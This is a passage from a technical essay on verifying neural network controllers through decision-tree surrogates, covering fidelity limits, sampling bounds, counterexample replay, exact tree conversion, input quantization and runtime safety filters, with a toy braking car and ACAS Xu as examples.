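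Fidelity does limit how often the network can break a rule that the trees satisfy, because this can happen only where the two disagree. If they disagree on a share δ of all states and the rule covers a share p, the network breaks the rule in at most δ/p of the states it covers. R1 covers 17.5% of the input space, so 99% fidelity would limit violations to 5.7% of that region. But rule 3 for ACAS Xu covers only about one part in 40 million of the input space. A tree ensemble could disagree with the network in every state the rule covers and still have a fidelity above 99.99999%.

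Researchers have seen trees behave safely where the network did not, and the reverse. Gisolfi's tree satisfied ACAS Xu rule 4 while the networks broke it, although that tree was copied from the lookup table, not the networks. The tree copies of the unsafe Turtlebot network were also safe. In toy Pong, however, the tree lost a run that its teacher did not.

In the planning tasks that Jain and colleagues tested, the best ensemble was safe whenever its teacher network was, as far as the verifier could determine. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because they had already discarded the networks and ensembles that behaved unsafely in test runs, which made matching verdicts more likely.

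### A false alarm

The two-tree surrogate violates R1 (brake if d is at most 10 and v is at least 6) because it coasts in states such as d = 9 and v = 7. The network brakes throughout R1's region, so someone who trusted the trees would reject a network that satisfies the rule.

The trees and the network can also both break a rule even though most of the trees' counterexamples are not counterexamples for the network. The altered version of R1 requires braking from v = 4.9 upwards. The network breaks it only in a triangle with an area of 0.01, while the trees break it in a box with an area of 14.2, where d is between 8 and 10 and v is between 4.9 and 12. The triangle lies inside the box, so only about one in 1,400 of the trees' counterexamples is also a counterexample for the network.

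### A false assurance

Rule R2 requires braking whenever d is at most 7 and v is at least 6. The trees satisfy it, because Tree 1 gives +1 at these distances and Tree 2 gives at least 0 at these speeds. The original network satisfies it too, but three extra ReLU units can change that:

b = 10,000 · [max(0, d − 2.99) − 2 · max(0, d − 3) + max(0, d − 3.01)]

The value of b is 0 up to d = 2.99, rises to 100 at d = 3, falls back to 0 at d = 3.01 and stays there. Suppose the network adds b to its score for coasting. At d = 3 the score for coasting is at least 100 and the score for braking is at most 18.5, so the car coasts at every speed. The network now breaks R2 in a strip just under 0.02 wide. The proof about the trees is still correct, but it doesn't reveal this fault.

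Random tests could easily miss the strip as well. It covers at most 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 of the 800 units of area, or one part in 2,000. The probability that a thousand uniform samples all miss it is at least

(1 − 1/2,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.61

The defect also lowers the trees' fidelity by less than 0.05 percentage points, far too little to notice in a sample of that size.

A strip this narrow can still cause a crash. A car at d = 3 and v = 6 can still stop, because it needs a distance of only 2.7. If the controller decides every half second, a single decision to coast there carries the car all the way to the obstacle. Weights of 10,000 would be unusual in a trained network, but ordinary weights can multiply across several layers to produce the same slope.

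### What sampling can support

Suppose the trees and the network disagree with probability p on a state drawn from some distribution. The probability that they agree on n independent samples is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If p were any larger, a sample without disagreements would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. So if n samples contain no disagreement, the disagreement rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

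A small rate can still matter over a long run. The chance of at least one disagreement in 1,000 steps is at most 1,000 times the rate per step, provided the samples come from the same mix of states as the run:

| Samples, all in agreement | Upper limit on the disagreement rate | Upper limit on the chance of a disagreement in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | no useful limit |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10% |
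| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

The samples also have to be independent, and consecutive states from one run are not. Sampling whole runs of the network and checking every step is simpler. If 3,000 independent runs contain no disagreement, at most about 0.1% of all runs contain one, again with 95% confidence. With 1,000 steps per run, this also takes three million comparisons.

If the network and the trees never disagree during a run, the trees would have produced the same run from the same start state and random events. A closed-loop proof about the trees therefore covers that run, so the network can break the proved property only in runs with a disagreement, which make up at most 0.1% of runs. The same 3,000 runs support about the same limit without the trees, provided that none of them breaks the property. But the trees extend the limit to every property they satisfy, including ones that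 nobody had thought of at the time of the test.

Few surrogates are accurate enough to benefit. Farooq and Iqbal's best trees for the drones had 97.9% fidelity, which would mean about 21 disagreements in 1,000 steps.

The limit also holds only for the distribution that supplied the samples. About 6,000 uniform samples would have a 95% chance of hitting the defective strip at least once, but samples from the network's ordinary runs might never hit it, no matter how many were taken. If the controller decides continuously and the car starts in a state where the original network coasts, the car has slowed to 1.5 or less by the time it reaches d = 3, and coasting is the normal action there. The defect would matter if an obstacle suddenly appeared at close range, which doesn't happen in those runs.

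### Replaying counterexamples on the network

A counterexample from the trees is still useful because anyone can test it on the network. For an input-output rule, the test is to run the network on the counterexample's state and check the action. If the rule forbids that action, the network breaks the rule, even if the trees copy it poorly. If the rule permits the action, the counterexample was a false alarm, but the network may still break the rule in other states.

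A tree verifier can also supply a whole box of counterexamples, which narrows the search for faults in the network. Under the altered version of R1, a thousand random states from the rule's whole region would have about a 6% chance of hitting the triangle where the network fails, while a thousand from the trees' faulty box would have about a 50% chance. This works only if the trees have a fault in roughly the same place as the network. The trees satisfy R2 everywhere, so there is no box of counterexamples to direct a search to the strip at d = 3.

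For a closed-loop property, the tester has to simulate the network from the start state of the trees' losing run. The network's run may diverge from the trees' run as soon as the two controllers output different actions. If the environment is deterministic and the simulation is accurate, the test shows whether the network also violates the property from that start state, but not from any other. If the environment is random, the result also depends on which random events the simulation includes.

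Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, built a complete method around replaying counterexamples. Their networks read strings of symbols and accept or reject each one. The surrogate is a finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed number of internal states as it reads the string. The method works as follows:

1. Learn an automaton by asking the network about selected strings.
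2. Check whether the automaton accepts any string that the rule forbids.
3. If it does, give that string to the network. If the network accepts it too, the fault is real. If not, use the string to correct the automaton and return to step 2.
4. If the automaton satisfies the rule, compare it with the network on random strings. If the network accepts a string that the automaton rejects, use that string to correct the automaton and return to step 2. If there is no such string, report that the rule holds.

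This procedure found the networks' mistakes faster than random testing or extracting an automaton and then checking it. A loop in the automaton often turned one counterexample into a family of them. The same procedure would work with trees, by adding each false alarm to the training data, labelled with the network's action.

A "holds" verdict from this method is only statistical, because step 4 relies on sampling. Khmelnitsky and colleagues base their guarantee on Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the gap between a sample average and the true one. Their printed formula appears to swap two symbols. With that corrected, limiting the error rate to 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 1.8 million samples, whereas the 3/n rule takes 3,000, all error-free. Hoeffding's inequality requires more samples because it also applies when some of them contain errors.

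### Explain the black box, or replace it?

Researchers who study how to explain AI decisions have a similar dispute. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues against fitting a simple model to a black box, meaning a model that is secret or too complicated for people to follow. If the simple model matched the black box completely, nobody would need the black box. If it matches, say, 90% of the time, 10% of its explanations are wrong, and a user can't tell which ones. Developers also have to troubleshoot two models instead of one.

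Rudin's alternative is to use an interpretable model from the start, which here would mean letting the trees control the machine. Rudin argues that on structured data with meaningful inputs, this often reduces accuracy little or not at all. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. Interpreting the results helped more than the choice of algorithm, because it exposed problems in the data.

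Rudin also objects that a surrogate may reach the same answers in a different way. COMPAS is a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its predictions, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But COMPAS may use only age, criminal history and other inputs correlated with race.

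Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls this kind of criticism the "rationalization objection". The objection is that the surrogate computes its answers differently from the original model and that some of those answers are different. Fleisher replies that scientists learn a great deal from idealised models that are false in both respects. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) likewise accepts simplified explanations, provided their users stay aware of where the explanations depart from the truth.

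Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, is stricter and allows a simplification to distort only what makes no difference to the result. The ideal gas law meets this condition at low pressure, where the forces it ignores between particles hardly matter. A Dutch model of nitrogen pollution does not, because it assumed that deposits from roads spread only 5 km while deposits from farms spread much further, and so put too much of the blame on farms. Sullivan finds that leading explanation methods often fail this test.

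How the trees compute their answers doesn't matter for verification, because R1 concerns only the action. If the trees chose the same action as the network in every state of R1's region, a proof about one would hold for the other. Different answers do matter, because in any state where the two disagree, the network could break R1 even though the trees obey it. Defending the trees as an idealisation doesn't solve this problem. The ideal gas law describes a balloon well but fails at high pressure, so an engineer can't use it to certify a high-pressure tank.

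Rudin's argument therefore applies more strongly to proofs than to explanations. But it doesn't count against using surrogates to find faults, because replaying a counterexample on the network shows whether the surrogate was wrong.

In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) make a related point about models that scientists train to learn about the world. They argue that even a perfect explanation of a perfectly accurate model wouldn't show that the world works as the model does, because different mechanisms can produce the same outcomes. Verification is easier in this respect. A safety rule restricts only the outcomes, so if the trees and the network agreed perfectly, a proof about the trees would also hold for the network.

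Recent experiments give further reasons not to rely on a single fidelity score. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted simple surrogates to networks that predict numbers. Some surrogates matched their network closely but predicted the real data worse than a linear model trained directly on that data. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examines open language models as stand-ins for closed ones, finds that two models can give similar predictions while relying on different parts of the input. It recommends checking a surrogate at the level of the intended analysis. For a safety rule, that means comparing the surrogate's action with the network's in every state the rule covers.

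*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) tests an explanation by using it to reconstruct the model's predictions on unseen data. Selbæk and Hammer found that the best method depends on whether the inputs vary independently. They also damaged explanations on purpose to see whether common quality measures would detect the damage. Two of these, complexity and sparseness, gave the damaged versions better scores.

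What an explanation can establish also depends on what else is known about the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model might behave on other inputs. One common kind, a counterfactual explanation, presents another input that gets a different answer. The paper proves that this is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but informative if there is a limit on how fast the model's output can change. Without such a limit, agreement between the trees and the defective braking network at d = 2.9 and d = 3.1 is no evidence that they agree at d = 3.

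## Can the gap between trees and network be closed?

There are three ways to close the gap, each with a drawback. An algorithm can rewrite a network exactly as a tree, but the tree's leaves are not boxes and the tree may be enormous. A verifier can prove a limit on how much the surrogate and the network differ, but only by analysing the network. Engineers can also change what the machine runs so that a simpler proof covers it.

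### Rewriting the network as a tree

A ReLU network is a linear function for each fixed pattern of on and off units, so a tree that tests the units one after another can reproduce it exactly. Each test asks whether a weighted sum of the inputs is above zero. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, build such a tree from the root down. At each node, their algorithm works out which region of states arrives there and applies the first of these rules that fits:

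1. If some unit can be either on or off within the region, split on that unit. The algorithm goes through the layers in order, so it already knows the state of every earlier unit, and the new unit's sum is a linear function of the inputs.
2. If every unit's state is fixed but more than one action can have the top score, split on the difference between two scores.
3. Otherwise, the same action wins throughout the region, so make the node a leaf with that action.

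The algorithm uses a linear program to check whether a region contains any states, and it prunes every branch that no state can reach.

For the braking network, the root tests whether v − d/2 is above 0. If it is, the first unit is on and the second must be off, so that branch ends in a leaf that brakes. Otherwise, the first unit is off, and the second is on except along the line v = d/2. The algorithm therefore splits once more, but both resulting leaves coast. A tree that tested both units on every path would have a fourth leaf for the impossible case where both are on.

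Both coasting leaves require v to be at most d/2, which is impossible in R1's region. This proves R1 for both the tree and the network, because the two choose the same action in every state. As before, this assumes exact arithmetic.

### How large does the exact tree get?

Without pruning, the tree doubles in size with every unit. *Unveiling Options with Neural Decomposition* (2024), which uses the same kind of tree to extract reusable parts of a policy, reports that a network with one hidden layer of m units gives a tree with 2^(m+1) − 1 nodes. In *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, Lee and Jaakkola (2019) instead use networks to train trees with slanted tests, and find that M units are enough to represent a tree with 2^M leaves.

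Pruning helps most when there are few inputs. With two inputs, a layer of 32 units corresponds to 32 lines that divide a plane into at most 529 pieces. Two such layers give at most 529², or about 280,000 pieces, compared with 2^64 possible patterns. Chang and colleagues prove that the pruned tree grows only polynomially with the width of the layers if the numbers of inputs, layers and actions are fixed. But the exponent depends on the numbers of inputs and layers, so the limit for ACAS Xu remains the earlier figure of about 1.8 × 10^38 regions.

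The exact tree also loses the main advantage of ordinary trees, which is that checking a leaf against a rule takes only a few comparisons. Its leaves are polytopes, so each check requires solving a linear program. Tools such as VoTE and Veritas, which rely on boxes, can't be used on it.

Chang and colleagues converted each of their networks in less than a minute, but the networks were small, with one or two hidden layers of eight units for cart-pole. They then used the same solver to verify closed-loop properties of both the networks and the trees.

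One experiment encoded a whole run as a single formula, with a copy of the controller for every step. The task was MountainCar, in which an underpowered car must climb out of a valley, and the network had only one hidden unit. Within 60,000 seconds, the solver could handle runs of up to 38 steps for the network and 64 for its three-leaf tree. For cart-pole, it could not handle more than ten steps with any controller.

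They therefore switched to enclosing the reachable states in a box after every step or two and restarting from that box. This allowed runs of 200 steps for MountainCar and 25 for cart-pole. Verifying the tree was up to 21 times faster than verifying the network for MountainCar and up to twice as fast for cart-pole, with larger gains for deeper networks. The solver needs extra variables for every network unit at each step, whereas the tree links the state directly to the action.

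These gains are relative to the researchers' own solver, and they left a comparison with leading verifiers for future work. Most modern verifiers already build part of the same tree through branch and bound. *Learning to Split* (2025) describes how this search can stop as soon as it has settled the property. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) adds that these verifiers use bounds to discard impossible combinations early. Building the whole tree is therefore probably wasted effort for a single input-output rule, but it makes more sense for a closed-loop proof, which uses the same controller hundreds of times.

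### Growing regions around simulated runs

Sadraddini, Shen and Bastani (2019), in *Polytopic Trees for Verification of Learning-Based Controllers*, avoid converting the whole network. A polytopic tree records regions of the state space from which the real controller is certain to succeed or certain to fail. Despite its name, it is not a surrogate for the controller. The controller can be a ReLU network or a decision tree, and the environment must also be piecewise linear.

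The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Pick a state that it hasn't classified yet and simulate the controller from there.
2. Stop when the run enters the goal, leaves the permitted states or reaches a region that is already classified.
3. At each step of the run, find the piece of the state space around the current state where the controller and the environment are linear.
4. Use a linear program to widen the run into a chain of polytopes. Each must stay within its linear piece and lead into the next, and the last must lie inside the region where the run ended.

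Every state in the chain then has the same outcome as the simulated run. The algorithm adds the chain to the tree as a new branch, so the safe region grows outwards from the goal. Users can stop at any time and keep what the algorithm has proved so far.

Sadraddini and colleagues verified decision trees that VIPER had trained to control a pendulum that can bounce off a wall. The neural network the trees imitated was too large to verify, so they had to train much smaller networks, which controlled the pendulum poorly. For some of these networks, the verification algorithm found a thin strip of unsafe states inside a large safe region.

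The method leaves no gap because it analyses the controller that runs the machine. However, each polytope must fit inside one linear piece, and a network may have a huge number of tiny pieces. A decision tree has only one piece per leaf, so this method also works better for trees.

### Proving a limit on the error

The surrogate doesn't have to match the network exactly if a verifier can prove how far apart they are. Let f_a be the network's score for action a and g_a the surrogate's, and suppose they never differ by more than e for any action. If the surrogate chooses a, and its score for a is more than 2e above its score for every other action b, then

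f_a ≥ g_a − e > g_b + e ≥ f_b

so the network also chooses a.

The earlier ensemble divides speed and distance into ten equal intervals each, and its sum approximates v − d/2. Speed and d/2 are each at most 1 from their values at the middle of the interval, so the sum is off by at most 2. This bound takes the place of 2e. The ensemble's sum is above 2 or below −2 in 72 of the 100 boxes, and the network must choose the same action there. The two actually agree in 95% of the input space, more than the 72% that the bound guarantees.

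R1's region overlaps 21 of the boxes. In 20 of them the ensemble's sum is at least 4, which proves that the network brakes. In the remaining box, where d is between 8 and 10 and v between 6 and 8, the sum is exactly 2, so this argument fails there. A direct check of the network on that small box completes the proof, because v − d/2 is at least 1 there.

The margin also helps verify closed-loop properties. By the same reasoning, the action the network chooses always has a surrogate score within 2e of the highest. A verifier can follow every action within that range, instead of only the surrogate's choice. If all the resulting runs are safe, the network is safe too. False alarms become more likely, however, because the verifier follows more runs, including some that the network would never produce.

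### Is the limit easier to prove than the rule?

One line of arithmetic gives e for this toy network, but proving the bound e for a trained network is itself a verification problem. If a leaf gives an action the score 7 and e is 0.5, the verifier has to prove that the network's score for that action stays between 6.5 and 7.5 throughout the leaf's box. It has to do this for every action in every leaf or, for an ensemble, in every feasible combination of leaves.

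In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2025) shows that checking whether such box-shaped rules hold for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is therefore NP-complete, so no efficient algorithm can handle every case unless P = NP.

A smaller e leaves fewer states undecided, but it needs smaller boxes. With five inputs, halving e can multiply the number of boxes by 32. However, most units stay either on or off throughout a small box, so quick bounds are often enough. A computer can also check many boxes in parallel.

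*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Damour and colleagues compared neural networks for ACAS Xu with the lookup table the networks were meant to copy. Damour's team fixed both aircraft's speeds and the time until loss of vertical separation, then divided the three remaining inputs into 304,000 boxes. A fast bounding tool checked each box first, and slower exact solvers checked the ones it left undecided. The networks agreed with the table in about 95% of cases. A table that gives one answer per box is much like a tree, so the same procedure could certify a tree surrogate.

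Proving a limit on the gap between the trees and the network is a lot of work for one rule, and current verifiers can check most ACAS Xu rules directly in seconds. The limit is more useful if there are many rules, or if people will write new ones later, because it covers them all. It is also more useful for a long closed-loop proof.

Most work on proving that two models agree compares one network with another. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) wanted to show that a network still behaves the same after pruning. Researchers already knew that checking whether two ReLU networks' scores stay within a given distance is co-NP-complete. Teuber, Kern and colleagues prove the same for checking whether the networks always choose the same answer, and they point out that networks with close scores can still choose differently.

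Pruning nearly always changes some answers, so they require agreement only where the original network is confident. If the original gives an action a probability of at least 90%, that action's score is higher than every other by at least ln 9, or about 2.2. By the margin argument, the second network must then choose the same action if each of its scores differs from the original's by less than about 1.1.

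VeryDiff tracks the difference between two neural networks layer by layer. On networks that classify particle collisions, it proved agreement in 77 cases, compared with 18 for α,β-CROWN. But it works best when the two networks have similar weights, and a tree has no layers to pair with a network's, so the speed gains don't carry over to tree surrogates.

Another option is for the tree to test the network's own units. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) trains a decision tree to predict the network's answer from which units are on. Each path through the tree becomes a claim of the form "if these units are on and those are off, the answer is c", which a solver tries to prove. If the solver finds a counterexample, the method makes the condition stricter. *Prophecy* (2025), a newer tool for this approach, uses Marabou for the proofs. The proven claims are about the network itself,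 but their conditions concern its units, so a rule like R1 needs a further proof about which states switch those units on.

Statistical methods take less work but give weaker guarantees. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) uses a surrogate to bound a model's error rate with high probability, which still allows rare failures. Farooq and Iqbal built their trees' mistakes into the model of the drones. At each leaf, the drone usually takes the tree's action but sometimes takes a random one, at a rate based on held-out data. In simulations, the original networks' safety figures were within 0.6 percentage points of the model's. Farooq and Iqbal don't claim that their model errs on the safe side. It treats mistakes as chance events, whereas a network may make the same mistake every time it reaches a certain state.

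### Rounding the network's inputs

A small change to a neural network controller, rounding its inputs, can give it the boxes that make trees easy to check. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, round each input to the nearest value on a grid before it reaches the network, so the network gives the same answer for all states that round to the same grid point. The network then acts like a tree with one leaf box per grid point, which removes the need to train a surrogate and measure how far it differs from the network.

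The grid for their version of ACAS Xu had 860,672 points. Running a network with seven hidden layers of 100 units on every point took 0.87 seconds, and the stored outputs are enough to check any input-output rule. Checking one rule that involved only 60 grid points took 0.002 seconds, compared with 171 seconds for ReluVal, an older network verifier. The results also account for rounding errors if the check runs the same software as the machine. Adding the rounding step slowed the network by about 2%.

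The output again changes in steps, and the grid becomes too large if there are many inputs. Ten inputs with 20 values each give about 10^13 points, which would take roughly four months at a million points per second.

Christensen and colleagues also use a grid, but they correct the network's mistakes. Their "safety net" stores the right answer for every grid point where the network differs from the original table. At runtime, the system rounds the state, looks it up in the safety net and runs the network only if it finds no entry. They tested this on simplified open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical collision avoidance systems.

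| System | Networks | Grid points | Correct without the safety net | Size of networks | Size of safety net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 40 | 2.2 million | 99.65% | 3.2 MiB | 1.5 MiB |
| Vertical | 9 | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 1.4 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

The combined system matches the table at every grid point no matter how poor the network is, but a worse network requires a larger safety net. Matching the table does not show that the table itself prevents collisions.

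The high averages may hide errors where they matter most. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) found that ACAS Xu networks matched the lookup table in only about 57% to 70% of the states that call for an avoidance manoeuvre. The paper compresses the table with decision diagrams instead of networks, partly because safety nets use up some of the space that the networks save.

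### Using verified trees as a backup

Verified trees can also supervise a network, but they should override it only when its action is unacceptable. If they overrode it at every disagreement, the machine would always take the trees' action, making the network redundant.

For input-output rules, a filter can check whether the rules allow the network's action in the current state and use the trees' action if they don't. If a verifier has proved that the trees obey all the rules, the combined controller obeys them too, whatever the network does. But a filter can also enforce such rules without a second controller. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) adds a filter to the network's output that guarantees the relevant rules for all 45 ACAS Xu networks.

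Trees are more useful as a backup for closed-loop safety, because an action that looks harmless now may leave the machine in a state where no later action can keep it safe. The filter therefore needs a set of states from which the trees provably keep the machine safe indefinitely. It allows the network's action only if every possible next state is in that set and the machine stays safe on the way there. Otherwise, the trees act. A machine that starts in the set therefore never leaves it.

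For the braking car, a tree with a single leaf that always brakes is enough. The car needs a distance of 0.075v² to stop, so the safe set contains every state where d is greater than this. If the controller decides every half second, the filter lets the car coast only if d − v/2 is also greater than 0.075v².

The defective network that coasts around d = 3 is now harmless. At v = 6, the filter makes the car brake and stop 0.3 short of the obstacle. The original network coasts only when d is at least 2v, so the filter never overrides it while the car is moving slower than 20.

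For more complex systems, finding the safe set is the hard part. Sadraddini and colleagues suggest using their verified regions to combine controllers that are safe in different parts of the state space. A filter could also use such regions to determine when it can still hand control to the trees. The trees could be small and fairly clumsy, since they would act only in emergencies.

The guarantee holds only if the model of the environment includes every next state that can really occur. It also covers only safety. The machine could still go back and forth without ever reaching its goal if the network keeps steering it toward danger and the backup keeps overriding the network.
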